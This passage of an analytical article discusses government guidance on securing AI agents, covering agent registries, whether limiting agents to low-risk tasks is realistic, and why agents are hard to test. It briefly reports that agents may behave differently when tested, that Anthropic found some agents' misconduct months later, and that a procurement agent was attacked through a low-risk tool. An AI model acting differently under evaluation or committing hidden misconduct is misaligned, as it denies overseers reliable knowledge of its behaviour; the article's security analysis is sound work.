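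Forkast describes a discussion draft of a bill in which US Senator Mark Warner suggests a federal registry of trusted agents. Such a public list would not show a company what is running on its own laptops. Duties vary by country and industry, so these examples don't settle what any particular company has to record. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Doug Cossa's statement that the US government, too, has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

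### Is the advice too cautious?

Many organisations already use agents for more than low-risk tasks. Support agents read customer records, and coding agents change software that the business depends on. If they followed the agencies' advice literally, these organisations would have to withdraw agents that do useful work. Managers who consider that unrealistic may ignore the whole document, including the parts on tokens and permissions that they could adopt immediately. The guidance also barely covers the drawbacks of doing without agents, such as slower repairs to software flaws.

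The US government is also applying pressure in the other direction. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that the memo also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. National security agencies include the NSA, which had co-written the guidance a month earlier.

The agencies are cautious because they consider agents hard to test. They argue that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently when tested. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The record so far supports their doubts about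 testing. IBM's testers broke into a product whose safeguards looked sound on paper, and Anthropic found some of its agents' misconduct only months later.

The rest of the guidance is less strict than its introduction. The conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and the section on deployment recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages as they prove reliable. The guidance also includes safeguards for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took such actions. The low-risk rule therefore makes most sense as a starting point for new agents.

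It is also incomplete, because an agent can be risky even when its task is not. The attack on the procurement agent came through a low-risk tool, and an agent that only summarises news can be dangerous if it can send requests to the payroll system. A company that already uses agents for sensitive work could start with the agents whose mistakes it can't undo, and remove the access they don't need before deciding whether to withdraw them.
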